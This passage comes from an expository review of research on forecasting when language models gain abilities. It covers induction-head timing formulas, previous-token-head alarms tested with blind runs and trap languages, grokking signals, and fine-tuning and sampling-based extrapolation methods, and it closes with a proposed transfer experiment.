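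The formula fits its own data closely. Predicted and observed dates correlate at 0.986, and when the researchers fitted the formula to 28 models and tested it on the other seven, it explained 77–93% of the variation. However, tokens per step ranged from about 500 to 2 million across these models. When dates vary that widely, predictions can correlate almost perfectly with them and still be wrong by a large factor.

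### Checking the formula against other models

Howe measured the public Pythia checkpoints. The best induction score was 0.019 at 1.07 billion tokens, so no head was yet performing induction, but it had reached 0.93 by 2.1 billion. The induction head therefore appeared at least 30% later than the formula predicts, even though the formula was derived partly from data on Pythia models.

The formula's errors are larger for other models. The first generation of OLMo used about 4 million tokens per step. For that batch size, the formula gives a jump time of 1.1 to 1.3 billion tokens, depending on whether the context is 4,096 or 2,048, but Howe found that copying in that model was still below the threshold at 8 billion. Olsson's group used about a million tokens per step in their small models, with passages of at least 500 tokens. Whatever the exact batch size, the formula gives at most about 0.75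 billion tokens for these models, while Barez and colleagues summarise the observed window as roughly 2.5 to 5 billion.

| Models | Formula (billions of tokens) | Observed (billions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.8 | Between 1.07 and 2.1 |
| OLMo, first generation | 1.1–1.3 | Between 8 and 12 |
| Olsson's small models | At most 0.75 | About 2.5 to 5 |

Part of the gap arises because the formula dates the first bend in the curve, whereas the observed dates for OLMo mark the point where the model copies well. That difference is unlikely to explain a gap of a factor of six or more. Xu found fewer than three induction heads at 10 billion tokens in another OLMo model with about a billion parameters, which also suggests a late date. Aoyama and colleagues had left OLMo out because they assumed the transition came before its first checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens.

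A more likely cause is that the formula omits the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. In Howe's small models, halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay between the previous-token head and copying. Aoyama and colleagues also suggest that, beyond some context length, the added difficulty of finding the right earlier token may outweigh the benefit of seeing more text per step. The formula would then apply only to shorter contexts.

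It is best read as describing how batch size and context length shift the time of the jump when other settings stay the same. A developer who has already trained one model could use it to adjust the forecast for the next. For a new training recipe, the forecast can be off by a factor of several.

A forecast also has to say whether the head will form at all, and here the training text matters. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on text in which they controlled two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the passage, and reliability is how often such a token has the same successor as before. The approximate boundary for forming a strong induction head is

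$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

For a head to form when half the tokens are repeats, a repeated token has to be followed by the same token as before about 20% of the time, and this rises to about 37% if only a tenth are repeats. A developer can compute both quantities from the training data, so this is a useful check to run before watching for a head.

### Does model size change the date?

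Aoyama and colleagues left model size out of the formula because it had no detectable effect. Their best estimate of the effect was almost exactly zero, but the 95% interval is fairly wide. For a model ten times larger, it ranges from 26% fewer to 33% more steps to form the head.

Baherwani and colleagues, however, found that larger Pythia models gained copying and similar abilities earlier on average. They dated an ability from the first checkpoint at which a model's most probable answer to a given prompt is correct, while the other group used the moment when a head's score begins to rise. A small model might begin to form an induction head at the usual time but take longer before the copied token becomes its most probable answer.

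This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Aoyama and colleagues repeated their analysis using accuracy on repeated random tokens instead of the head's score, and model size still had no significant effect on when the rise began. However, they would have missed a difference in how long the rise takes. Their smallest models also had 50 million parameters, so they did not test the sizes at which Baherwani and colleagues found failures most common, 14 and 31 million.

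Public checkpoints are too far apart to show whether the time of a jump can be forecast. Howe found that all five Pythia runs tested, with 70 to 410 million parameters, started copying at some point between the same two checkpoints. But the later checkpoint comes after twice as much training as the earlier one, so one model could have started well before another.

If model size affects the answers more than it affects the heads, knowing when the head will form isn't enough to forecast when a particular model will give the right answer.

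### A previous-token head as the alarm

The formula gives the same date for every run with the same settings. Aoyama and colleagues trained six of their configurations with three seeds each, and the dates within a configuration typically differed by 2% to 15%. To predict those differences, a forecaster has to measure something in each run.

Howe measured previous-token heads, which normally form before the induction heads that depend on them. The main experiment used 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed. They were trained on an artificial language in which each token depended on the one before it and stretches of text repeated. The distance between repeats varied, so a model could not learn to copy by always looking back a fixed number of positions.

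The event to be forecast was a copy advantage of at least 2 in two consecutive tests. Copy advantage is the reduction in loss on repeated random tokens, and a reduction of 2 means the model typically gives the right token about seven times as much probability. The alarm went off when the best previous-token score in the first layer reached 0.10.

The 30 runs began to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. In every run, the alarm came 825 to 1,125 steps earlier. The median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the training before copying began. The alarms came in almost the same order as the starts of copying, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.977 (1 means the orders are identical).

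To turn alarms into dates, Howe used a method called split-conformal calibration:

1. For each of the first 15 runs, add 975 steps to the alarm to predict the event, and record the error.
2. Choose a margin large enough to cover 90% of such errors. With only 15 runs, the standard method simply takes the largest error.
3. Apply the same margin to predictions for the other 15 runs.

The margin was about 150 steps either way, so an alarm at step 5,200 would mean a jump was expected between steps 6,025 and 6,325. The jump fell within the expected window in all 15 remaining runs. This is better than guessing the same step for every run, which would need a window of 1,750 steps to cover the whole group.

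### Why not just watch the loss?

Loss is the obvious alternative because developers already record it. Howe searched in hindsight for the best loss threshold and found that the step at which a run's loss crossed it ranked the runs as well as the attention signal did, with a correlation of 0.977. But the loss crossed the threshold a median of only 50 steps before the jump, and in at least one run it crossed 25 steps after. The loss was falling because the model was already learning to copy.

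Howe had planned to compare the two signals only by how well they ranked the runs, and reports that the attention signal did not outperform the other on that test. A ranking score can't distinguish a signal that forecasts a jump from one that detects it soon after it happens, so any claim about a warning signal should also report how far ahead of the jump the signal appears.

The comparison is incomplete because Howe gives results for only one loss threshold in this experiment. A higher threshold would be reached sooner and might have given more warning, though with a somewhat worse ranking. On the Pythia checkpoints, the best loss threshold gave one checkpoint's warning, which was better than Howe had expected. The attention signal came earlier than the loss signal in four of the five runs.

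Early behaviour predicted the time of the jump less well than either. In Howe's main experiment, copying improved slightly before the jump, but the timing of this improvement was almost unrelated to the timing of the jump (a correlation of −0.03).

Loss curves may be more useful for predicting whether a jump will happen than when. Howe cites work by Notsawo and colleagues, who used oscillations early in the loss curve to predict whether a model would grok, but did not predict when it would.

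### Three blind tests

Howe then settled on the rule, published it in a code repository and trained new models with different settings. The first two tests used the same window as before, from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The third used a more general rule.

| Test | Change in the new runs | Events inside the window | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Wider model, less repetition in the text | 10 of 10 | 1,012 |
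| Second | New artificial language | 9 of 10 | 988 |
| Third, general rule | New learning rate | 5 of 5 | Not given |

None of these tests produced a false alarm in the negative runs. The results are impressive for a fixed rule, but the changes were modest. Howe calls the language in the second test "entirely different", but the same program generated it, using a new random table of which tokens tend to follow which. The samples were also small, and 19 successes out of 20 in the first two tests are compatible with a true coverage as low as 78%.

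Howe suspected that the fixed delay of 975 steps would not hold in general, and tested this by changing the speed of training. Halving the learning rate made the delay 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Either change would put the event far outside the original window. The first two blind tests had succeeded because their changes happened to have little effect on the pace of learning.

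The proportion varied less. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84% of the training needed to reach the event (range 74% to 90%), so the event usually came at about 1.19 times the alarm step. Howe therefore replaced the fixed delay with a window from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step and used the third blind test to test it.

This rule works across more settings, but it is much less precise. After an alarm at step 5,500, the predicted window runs from about step 6,105 to step 7,480. The window is 1,375 steps wide, compared with the 1,750 steps between the earliest and latest events in the main experiment. The rule adds little for a developer who already knows the range of event times from several runs with the same settings, so it is useful mainly in new settings, where there are no earlier runs.

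The third test was also easy to pass. The window covers almost the whole range of ratios in the earlier 80 runs, and the five new runs had ratios between 1.16 and 1.23. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true coverage of only 55%.

Howe does not know why the proportion is so stable. One suggestion is that different parts of the task compete for the same training signal. A simpler possibility is that slower training delays every milestone by about the same factor. Many other measurements might then keep a steady ratio too. Comparing the ratio for previous-token heads with the ratio for another milestone, such as an early loss threshold, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

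Howe's batch-size result also conflicts with the formula from Aoyama and colleagues. Assuming the delay is a constant share of the total, halving the batch size more than doubled the number of steps before copying began, while the formula predicts an increase of only 29%. Howe used different models and text, so both results could be right in their own settings, but neither ratio is safe to apply to a new one.

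### When the head forms for another reason

Previous-token heads are useful for more than copying, but this didn't matter in Howe's first artificial language, where the next token depended only on the current one unless the text was repeating. Howe trained ten models on a version with no repetition, expecting previous-token heads to form anyway and cause false alarms. The heads didn't form, and the highest scores stayed between 0.036 and 0.061, well below the alarm level of 0.10. Five one-layer models, which can't form ordinary induction heads, also caused no false alarms.

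Howe then designed a trap language to make the alarm fail. The next token also depended on one piece of information about the token before the current one, so a previous-token head improved predictions even in text without repetition. Howe trained ten models that could not learn to copy, and the alarm went off in all ten, between steps 650 and 4,400.

Ordinary language is more like the trap than like the first language. In English, the word after "of" depends heavily on what came before "of", so previous-token heads are useful to a model whether or not it ever learns to copy. In a real training run, the simple alarm is therefore likely to give false alarms whenever copying fails to develop.

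To fix the alarm, Howe required two signs at the same test, a previous-token head and a small early improvement in copying. The improvement in copying alone set off brief false alarms in two of ten runs. The combined alarm produced no false alarms in the ten blocked runs or in the ten earlier runs without repetition. It ranked the events perfectly in ten runs where the model learned to copy, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

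These results are better than the original alarm's, but it isn't clear how much attention contributes to them. In the blocked runs, the previous-token head reached its threshold by step 4,400 at the latest. If it forms as early in runs that go on to copy, the improvement in behaviour determines when the combined alarm goes off, and the head would mainly filter out false alarms. Howe does not report the timing of the two parts separately.

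In the first language, the improvement in behaviour was also unrelated to the timing of the event, so its usefulness for forecasting depends on the training text. Howe notes that other kinds of trap are untested. For example, a language could reward a previous-token head and a small amount of copying without ever rewarding a full induction head.

The first rise in the induction score could also serve as an alarm. In the trap language, it had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the event and caused no false alarms, but its median lead was only 550 steps. A signal closer to the final mechanism should react less to unrelated learning, but it is also likely to give less warning.

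### Leads in public checkpoints

Howe checked whether events occur in the same order in models trained by others, using five Pythia runs and two generations of OLMo. In all seven, the previous-token head passed its threshold before the model could copy.

| Model | Checkpoint with the head but not the ability | Previous-token score | Copy advantage | First checkpoint with the ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
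| Pythia | 1.07 billion tokens | 0.37 | 0.02 | 2.1 billion |
| OLMo, first generation | 8 billion | 0.43 | 0.71 | 12 billion |
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion | 0.22 | −0.14 | 21 billion |

This is the best evidence so far that an attention change comes before copying in ordinary language models, because it compares the head with the model's behaviour, not just with another property of the head. Howe also fixed the thresholds before looking at the OLMo models, which differ from Pythia in architecture, data and tokenizer.

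The size of the lead is uncertain. In OLMo 2, the head was present at 1 billion tokens and the copying ability at 21 billion, with no measurement in between. If copying began soon after the 1-billion-token checkpoint, the lead could be very short. The spacing of the Pythia checkpoints creates the same uncertainty on a smaller scale. Howe reports leads of one to eight checkpoints for Pythia, but the longest may be an artefact, because a late outlier distorted the result for one of the five runs under the event definition used at the time.

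These checkpoints can't test the general rule either. For OLMo 2, an alarm at exactly 1 billion tokens would imply an event between 1.11 and 1.36 billion tokens, but no checkpoint could confirm or refute that. There are also no negative runs, since all seven models learned to copy, so an alarm that always went off early in training would have had a perfect record.

A proper test would require many runs of an ordinary language model with the same settings, measured at closely spaced steps. Baherwani and colleagues used ten seeds per model size, which would provide the repetition, but the period that matters falls between their checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000.

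### What went wrong on grokking runs

Howe had first tried to forecast grokking in 466 runs of small networks that learned modular arithmetic or classified handwritten digits. Most of the signals were not attention patterns, but the problems that made the forecasts fail would also affect attention signals.

On the digit task, a forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay before the networks generalised. It caused no false alarms on runs whose learned structure prevented generalisation. But it did much worse when Howe applied it to runs in which an intervention had changed when the networks generalised. The weight norm, a measure of the overall size of the parameters, also did much worse on these runs, with its median lead falling to zero. The intervention held the norm at a level where untreated networks never generalise, so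 the usual signal did not appear.

The intervention disturbed the extra measurements that had prevented false alarms. A simpler probe of what the network had learned kept a lead of 4,400 to 16,400 steps, but it gave more false alarms on other data. Howe's best solution combined that probe with a range for the norm taken from earlier research on why networks grok, and it kept a median lead of 12,400 steps. Thresholds fitted to one task still failed on the other.

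No forecaster could keep its false-alarm rate below 5% on modular arithmetic. Some networks had formed the right internal structure but could not generalise, and these showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before their jump. An attention head that is necessary but not sufficient for an ability could cause false alarms in the same way.

Another measurement initially gave a lead of 34,200 steps without using any labels. It would have looked like the strongest result in the paper if Howe hadn't tested it on new runs, where it gave false alarms. The measurement had mostly been detecting which runs had received an intervention.

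Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, found a different early signal in transformers learning modular arithmetic. The signal is how far apart the model's parameters end up when it trains on the same two batches in opposite orders. In all 12 runs that grokked, this distance grew sharply 600 to 1,600 steps before the model reached 90% accuracy on new examples.

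It also grew 30- to 50-fold in runs that never generalised. It eventually grew much more in the successful runs, but the two groups overlapped early on, when a warning would be useful. This overlap would not have been visible in a study with only successful runs.

The lead also did not follow Howe's fixed proportion. When Xu lowered the learning rate, the lead grew faster than the time to grokking, and at the lowest rate it made up about 95% of that time. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports a similar pattern on two other tasks. A 95% lead means that the alarm went off after roughly 8,000 of 136,000 steps. Such an early alarm gives very little information about when grokking will happen unless the forecaster can also estimate how long to wait.

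### How far to trust the false-alarm rate

Howe reports that the combined alarm produced no false alarms in 33 negative runs. With a true false-alarm rate of 8.7%, there would still be a 5% chance of that result, so the data rule out only rates above about 9%. This uncertainty matters when the ability is rare. If a developer monitors 100 runs and five of them will gain the ability, a 9% false-alarm rate would produce about eight or nine false alarms and at most five correct ones.

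The bound also assumes that future negative runs will resemble these 33. Howe deliberately caused all of them to fail, mainly by removing repetition from the text or a layer from the model. A run that fails for an unknown reason, such as an unlucky seed, might look much more like a successful one. This difference can matter a lot, since the simple alarm made no errors until the trap language, where it failed every time.

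Howe is the paper's only author and tested one ability, copying. The pre-registration consists of time-stamped entries in Howe's own public repository, with no outside body to check that every attempt was recorded. But the paper does list the predictions that failed, including several that weakened its main claim, and mentions two earlier trap languages that didn't work as intended.

No independent replication or detailed criticism seems to have appeared since the paper came out in July 2026. Replication would take little compute, since Howe trained the 118 small language models on a single consumer graphics card. Howe also released the code, so another group could repeat the main experiment with new seeds, design its own trap languages, and record when each half of the combined alarm goes off.

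## Would such forecasts work for the largest models and for complex abilities?

Such forecasts probably wouldn't work yet for the largest models or for complex abilities. The forecast of copying relied on a known precursor, dozens of runs with the same settings, and extra runs in which copying could not develop. Someone training a very large model usually has a single run and no known precursor, and Howe doesn't claim that the method works in that situation. Methods that use only a model's answers have predicted jumps in models with up to about four times the training compute of the models studied, but only on a few standard benchmarks.

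### Most abilities have no known precursor

Howe could base an alarm on previous-token heads because earlier research had explained how two heads copy a sequence. According to Howe, most abilities that worry developers have no known early component of this kind.

Researchers could look for a precursor in a smaller model that already has the ability, by working out which of its parts formed first. This works only if such a model exists and the larger model will solve the task in the same way. Even for copying, the attention heads involved differ between training runs and can change during a single run.

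Developers might instead forecast an ability from a model's rare correct answers. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, sampled answers to a question until one was correct or they reached about 100,000 attempts. A model that succeeds once in 50,000 attempts has an estimated success rate of 0.002%, which would appear as zero on an ordinary test. The researchers found that such tiny success rates often rise steadily with model size. Developers can measure them without knowing anything about the model's internals, as long as a program can check the answers.

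### One run instead of thirty

Howe set the width of the prediction window using 15 runs that differed only in their random seeds. A developer with only one large run can't do this. Experiments by Zhao and colleagues also suggest that seeds can affect more than timing.

For their addition task, the researchers trained 200 models of each size, each with a different random seed. With eight heads per layer, successful runs first appeared at three layers, but failure remained the most common outcome until the models were larger. The share of successful runs rose gradually between those sizes. If 30% of runs succeed at some size, three runs will all fail about a third of the time.

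They found a similar split in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and output layer 80 times, then trained each copy on news text mixed with MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, some copies scored near zero and others at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The distribution of training loss across the 80 copies had a single smooth peak, so the loss did not show the split. A model three times as large scored at or above chance with every seed.

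This experiment is stronger evidence about answer formats than about reasoning, because the copies that scored near zero had failed to learn how to answer a multiple-choice question. It also randomised only the last part of a finished model, and separate pretraining runs might vary more or less than these copies did.

Larger models may therefore need fewer seeds for abilities they can easily learn. But developers most want to forecast new abilities, which may be close to the limit of what the model can learn. Larger models also don't always produce more uniform outcomes. On a grammar task, three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, whereas most six-layer models reached 100% and some scored zero.

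One advantage of an attention signal is that developers can measure it in the large model's own training run, so it might show whether that model is on track to develop the ability. They could calibrate the signal on smaller models if the delay between signal and ability follows the same rule at both sizes.

### Small models can learn a rare task and forget it

That condition may fail for rare abilities. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, argue that a small model may never learn some tasks from a given mixture of data, however long it trains. Their starting point is a standard formula for the loss of a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens:

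$$L(N,D)=L_0+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

More data shrinks only the last term. If the middle term is large enough, a small model can't match a larger model's loss even with unlimited data. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula may not hold indefinitely, so they looked for a mechanism in a simpler setting.

They trained simple networks on a mixture of 32 regression tasks. Each task has several features that the network could learn, and they proved that the best network of width $N$ keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility:

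$$u_{k,j}=\pi_k\lambda_{k,j}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of the data from task $k$, and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is the importance of feature $j$ within that task. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare task 5%, and the importance of each task's features falls as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of about 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06. The rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05, so a network of width four learns nothing about the rare task, while one of width five starts to learn it.

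During training, a narrow network learns a little from each batch of rare examples, but updates for common tasks overwrite what it learned before the next rare batch arrives. A wide network has already learned the common tasks well, so they produce weaker updates and what it learns from the rare examples survives. To test this, the researchers withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then supplied the missing examples all at once. The total number of examples stayed the same, but longer gaps hurt narrow networks much more than wide ones.

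They repeated the test in OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 210 billion tokens. They inserted two artificial tasks into ordinary text: comparing two tokens according to a hidden order, and modular addition. Only the larger models learned the rare versions, and longer gaps between examples again worsened performance. In the 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text often pointed along the direction useful for the comparison task, but in the billion-parameter model they were almost perpendicular to it.

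A small model may therefore have no jump to predict. If it does, the timing can depend on how the relevant examples are spaced in the data. The researchers measured the interference in neurons of the first feed-forward layer, which had the largest effect on the answers, so monitoring attention might not reveal what was holding the small models back. They did not test models with more than 4 billion parameters.

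A developer could make the relevant examples more frequent in a small model's training data until the model learns the task, then look for a precursor in that model. Huang and colleagues suggest the same adjustment as a cheaper way to teach an ability than building a larger model. But changing the data would change when the jump happens, so the small model would be more useful for identifying the precursor than for estimating how long before the jump it appears.

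### Runs that never learn the ability

Nobody can measure a false-alarm rate without negative runs, in which the ability never appears. Howe suggests building a library of blocked runs like those used for copying, and thinks this is possible in principle at any scale.

Repetition was easy to leave out of artificial text, but a model can learn a complex ability from many parts of ordinary text. To train a model that could not write malicious software, for example, developers would have to decide how much other programming to remove as well. They would need to remove enough to keep the model from learning the ability, but not so much that the training run no longer resembled the one they wanted to monitor.

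Huang and colleagues' insertion method avoids this problem for artificial tasks, because leaving out the examples gives a negative run on otherwise ordinary text. Inserting the examples very rarely into a small model's training text gives another kind of negative run, in which the model has a chance to learn the task but fails. Such failures may be a harder test for an alarm than blocked runs, because some of the machinery for the task might still form.

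### Several routes to the same answer

A complex ability may depend on several circuits, or a model may have several circuits that can each produce the answer. Hu and colleagues show that these two cases have opposite effects on a forecast. They start from a standard curve for the success rate $P$ of a model with $N$ parameters:

$$P(N)=e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}$$

If a problem has several necessary steps and each follows such a curve, easy steps drive improvement early on and the hardest step limits it later. Performance then improves more slowly at large sizes than an extrapolation from small models would suggest. This is compatible with the steep climb that all-or-nothing scoring produces, because the standard curve also looks steep on an ordinary plot.

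When any one of several circuits is enough, a circuit that is useless in small models can overtake the others later. The following invented example has one route with $c=10$ and $\alpha=0.3$, and another with $c=40$ and $\alpha=0.9$:

| Relative model size | Success by route A | Success by route B | Success by the better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | Almost 0 | 0.005% |
| 10 | 0.67% | 0.65% | 0.67% |
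| 100 | 8% | 53% | 53% |

A curve fitted to the two smaller models would predict 8% for the largest, which would be badly wrong. Monitoring only the heads of route A would lead to the same error, even if they were tracked accurately.

Hu and colleagues found accelerating curves on five of eight tasks that required models to learn an unusual pattern from examples. A curve with two routes fitted these results better than the standard curve, but it has more adjustable numbers. The researchers call their check of the explanation superficial. They also fitted curves to the results on these tasks but did not predict them.

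A forecaster could reduce the risk by tracking each necessary part separately and waiting until the last one starts to form. This only helps with routes the forecaster knows about.

### Gains after pretraining

A signal from pretraining describes the model at that point. Developers then train it further, and they or their users may find better prompts or connect it to tools such as a calculator. A tool can improve the whole system without changing any attention weights.

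*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) shows that fine-tuning can change when a jump appears. The researchers tested checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, both by giving them a few examples in the prompt and by fine-tuning them on the task. Fine-tuned models began to succeed at earlier checkpoints, and more fine-tuning data made this happen even earlier. A checkpoint that had not reached the jump when prompted could therefore be past it when fine-tuned. The researchers don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up an internal change or brings out an ability that the model already has.

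A partial remedy is to briefly fine-tune every checkpoint and give it a standard set of prompts and tools before testing it. The forecast would then apply to something closer to the finished product, but it still could not account for techniques that developers invent after the training run.

### Bringing the jump forward

Snell and colleagues turned this shift into a forecasting method. They describe accuracy as flat until the pretraining loss $L$ falls to some value $E$, and rising in a straight line after that:

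$$\text{accuracy}=A\max(E-L,0)+B,\qquad E(D)=k(\log D)^{\alpha}+C$$

$D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples. They fine-tune weak checkpoints on different amounts of data, fit the curve, and extend it down to the few examples that fit in a prompt. Suppose accuracy starts to rise at a loss of 2.1 with 4,000 examples and at 2.0 with 500. If $\alpha$ is 1, the curve predicts that accuracy with five examples in the prompt will start to rise at a loss of about 1.8.

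For the main test, they fitted the curve only to the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, which scored near chance when prompted. The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value on all four benchmarks. To test how far ahead the method could predict, they left out the later checkpoints. The method still worked with 4.3 times less training compute than the jump required on MMLU and 3.9 times less on GSM8K, but only 2.3 times less on a grammar test and 1.9 times less on common-sense questions. On GSM8K, one attempt failed between two that succeeded.

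An error of 0.1 in the loss could mean a factor of two or three in the number of parameters, judging by the forecast Snell and colleagues made for APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. Even the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 solved almost nothing on it. They predicted that models would begin to succeed once the loss fell by another 0.15, which they converted to about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. That estimate is more than four times the size of the LLaMA 2 model. They could not check the forecast because doing so would have required a larger model trained on the same data.

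The method needs fine-tuning data for the ability in question, and Snell and colleagues warn that it may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. However, checkpoints from a single training run are enough to plot the curve, so a developer could use the method during a large run, alongside an attention monitor.

### Extrapolating from success rates and benchmark scores

Hu and colleagues used their repeated sampling on models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict how a 2.4-billion-parameter model would perform. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, they predicted a success rate of 5.987%, and the true rate was 5.990%. This was the most accurate of four predictions. For a second series of models, they predicted 4.40% on the same problems, against a true rate of 4.28%, and on a task of identifying films from emoji, their estimate was 19% too high.

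Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the target model needed only about 2.6 times as much compute as the largest model used for the forecast. The method also requires tasks on which guessing almost never works. On a four-option test, guessing gives an average score of 25%, which hides the tiny improvements that the method relies on.

Small models can sometimes be used to predict performance much further ahead. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* used a series of small models to predict the accuracy of two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, to within two percentage points on four multiple-choice tasks. Together, the small models needed 1% of the compute of the two targets. The method first predicts a loss from model size and data, then converts that loss into accuracy. According to Snell and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023)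 predicted performance at 1,000 times the compute of smaller models, for abilities those models had already begun to show. Hu and colleagues point out that OpenAI didn't disclose its method and acknowledged that some abilities remained unpredictable.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gives hints to small models that would otherwise score zero. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, and the method uses that relationship and model size to predict accuracy without hints. In the paper's main example, extrapolating from unhinted scores alone gives too high a prediction.

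| Method | What it needs | How far ahead researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head (Howe) | A known precursor, repeated runs and negative runs | Alarm after about 84% of the training before the jump |
| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | Task data for fine-tuning and a series of checkpoints | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute |
| Repeated sampling (Hu and colleagues) | Answers a program can check, and almost no success by guessing | About 2.6 times the compute |
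| Series of small models | Several small models and a benchmark on which loss predicts accuracy | About 100 times the compute |

In these numbers, the attention signal gives the least warning. But it is the only method in the table that researchers have used to predict differences between runs with identical settings, so the other methods don't replace it.

Extrapolation can also work without data from individual training runs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one capability score and finds that the best models gain 0.55 points a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. It projects a gain of 1.65 points over three years if that trend continues. This helps with planning, but a smooth trend in a combined score doesn't show when a particular ability will appear during training.

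### When the training recipe changes

All these methods assume that the next model will resemble the earlier ones. Howe advises rechecking an alarm after any change that could alter the pace of training, and a developer of large models may make many such changes at once.

Benchmark extrapolations have the same weakness. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found a close fit to a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experimental setup could change the trend completely. The accurate results on four multiple-choice tasks may therefore be weak evidence about a fifth. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a trained predictor that receives more information about each model, partly because performance on some tasks falls as models grow, or falls and then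 rises.

Refitting the forecast for each model series can help. Snell and colleagues tested a second OpenLLaMA series, trained on different text, and correctly predicted that it would improve on MMLU before the first. To compare the two series, they measured the loss of both on the same held-out web text, then fitted a new curve for each. The result is encouraging, but it required fine-tuning experiments on the new models. A warning based on attention changes would also need new calibration runs, which become more expensive as models grow.

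### A test of transfer

Researchers could test whether the approach extends to a multi-step ability without training a very large model. A suitable ability is the two-hop question with its facts in the prompt, because researchers know which tokens the heads should attend to. Ordinary web text may not teach it reliably, so the experiment would insert such questions into the text, with made-up symbols and four distracting chains. It could use models with 160 million parameters, each trained on 10 billion tokens:

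1. **Choose the difficulty.** In pilot runs, the researchers vary how often the questions appear until about half the seeds learn to answer them. The failures then have the same settings as the successes.
2. **Define the jump.** It could be 80% accuracy on new questions in two consecutive tests, where guessing among the five chain ends gives 20%. The researchers also record the loss on the answers.
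3. **Measure often.** Every 20 million tokens, they record how much attention the last token gives to the bridge and to the answer, along with the previous-token scores.
4. **Fix the forecast.** They train 40 runs with new seeds. They use 20 to set the alarm and the prediction window, publish both, and only then train and score the other 20.
5. **Add blocked runs.** In 30 runs, the correct answer is a randomly chosen chain end, which rewards guessing but not the second look-up. Another 30 contain only one-hop questions, which reward simple copying.

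Finding no false alarms in the 60 blocked runs would rule out false-alarm rates above about 5% for runs of those kinds. The 100 runs would need roughly 10²¹ arithmetic operations, about a tenth of the compute used to train the earliest checkpoints from which Snell and colleagues could forecast MMLU performance.

The researchers should then apply the published rule, unchanged, to a billion-parameter model with a different learning rate and a different mixture of text. They should also test the fine-tuning method, the repeated-sampling method and a simple loss threshold on the same checkpoints. Measuring the attention signal would be worth the extra work if it gave earlier warning than these methods at the same false-alarm rate, or if it predicted which of two otherwise identical runs would learn the ability.
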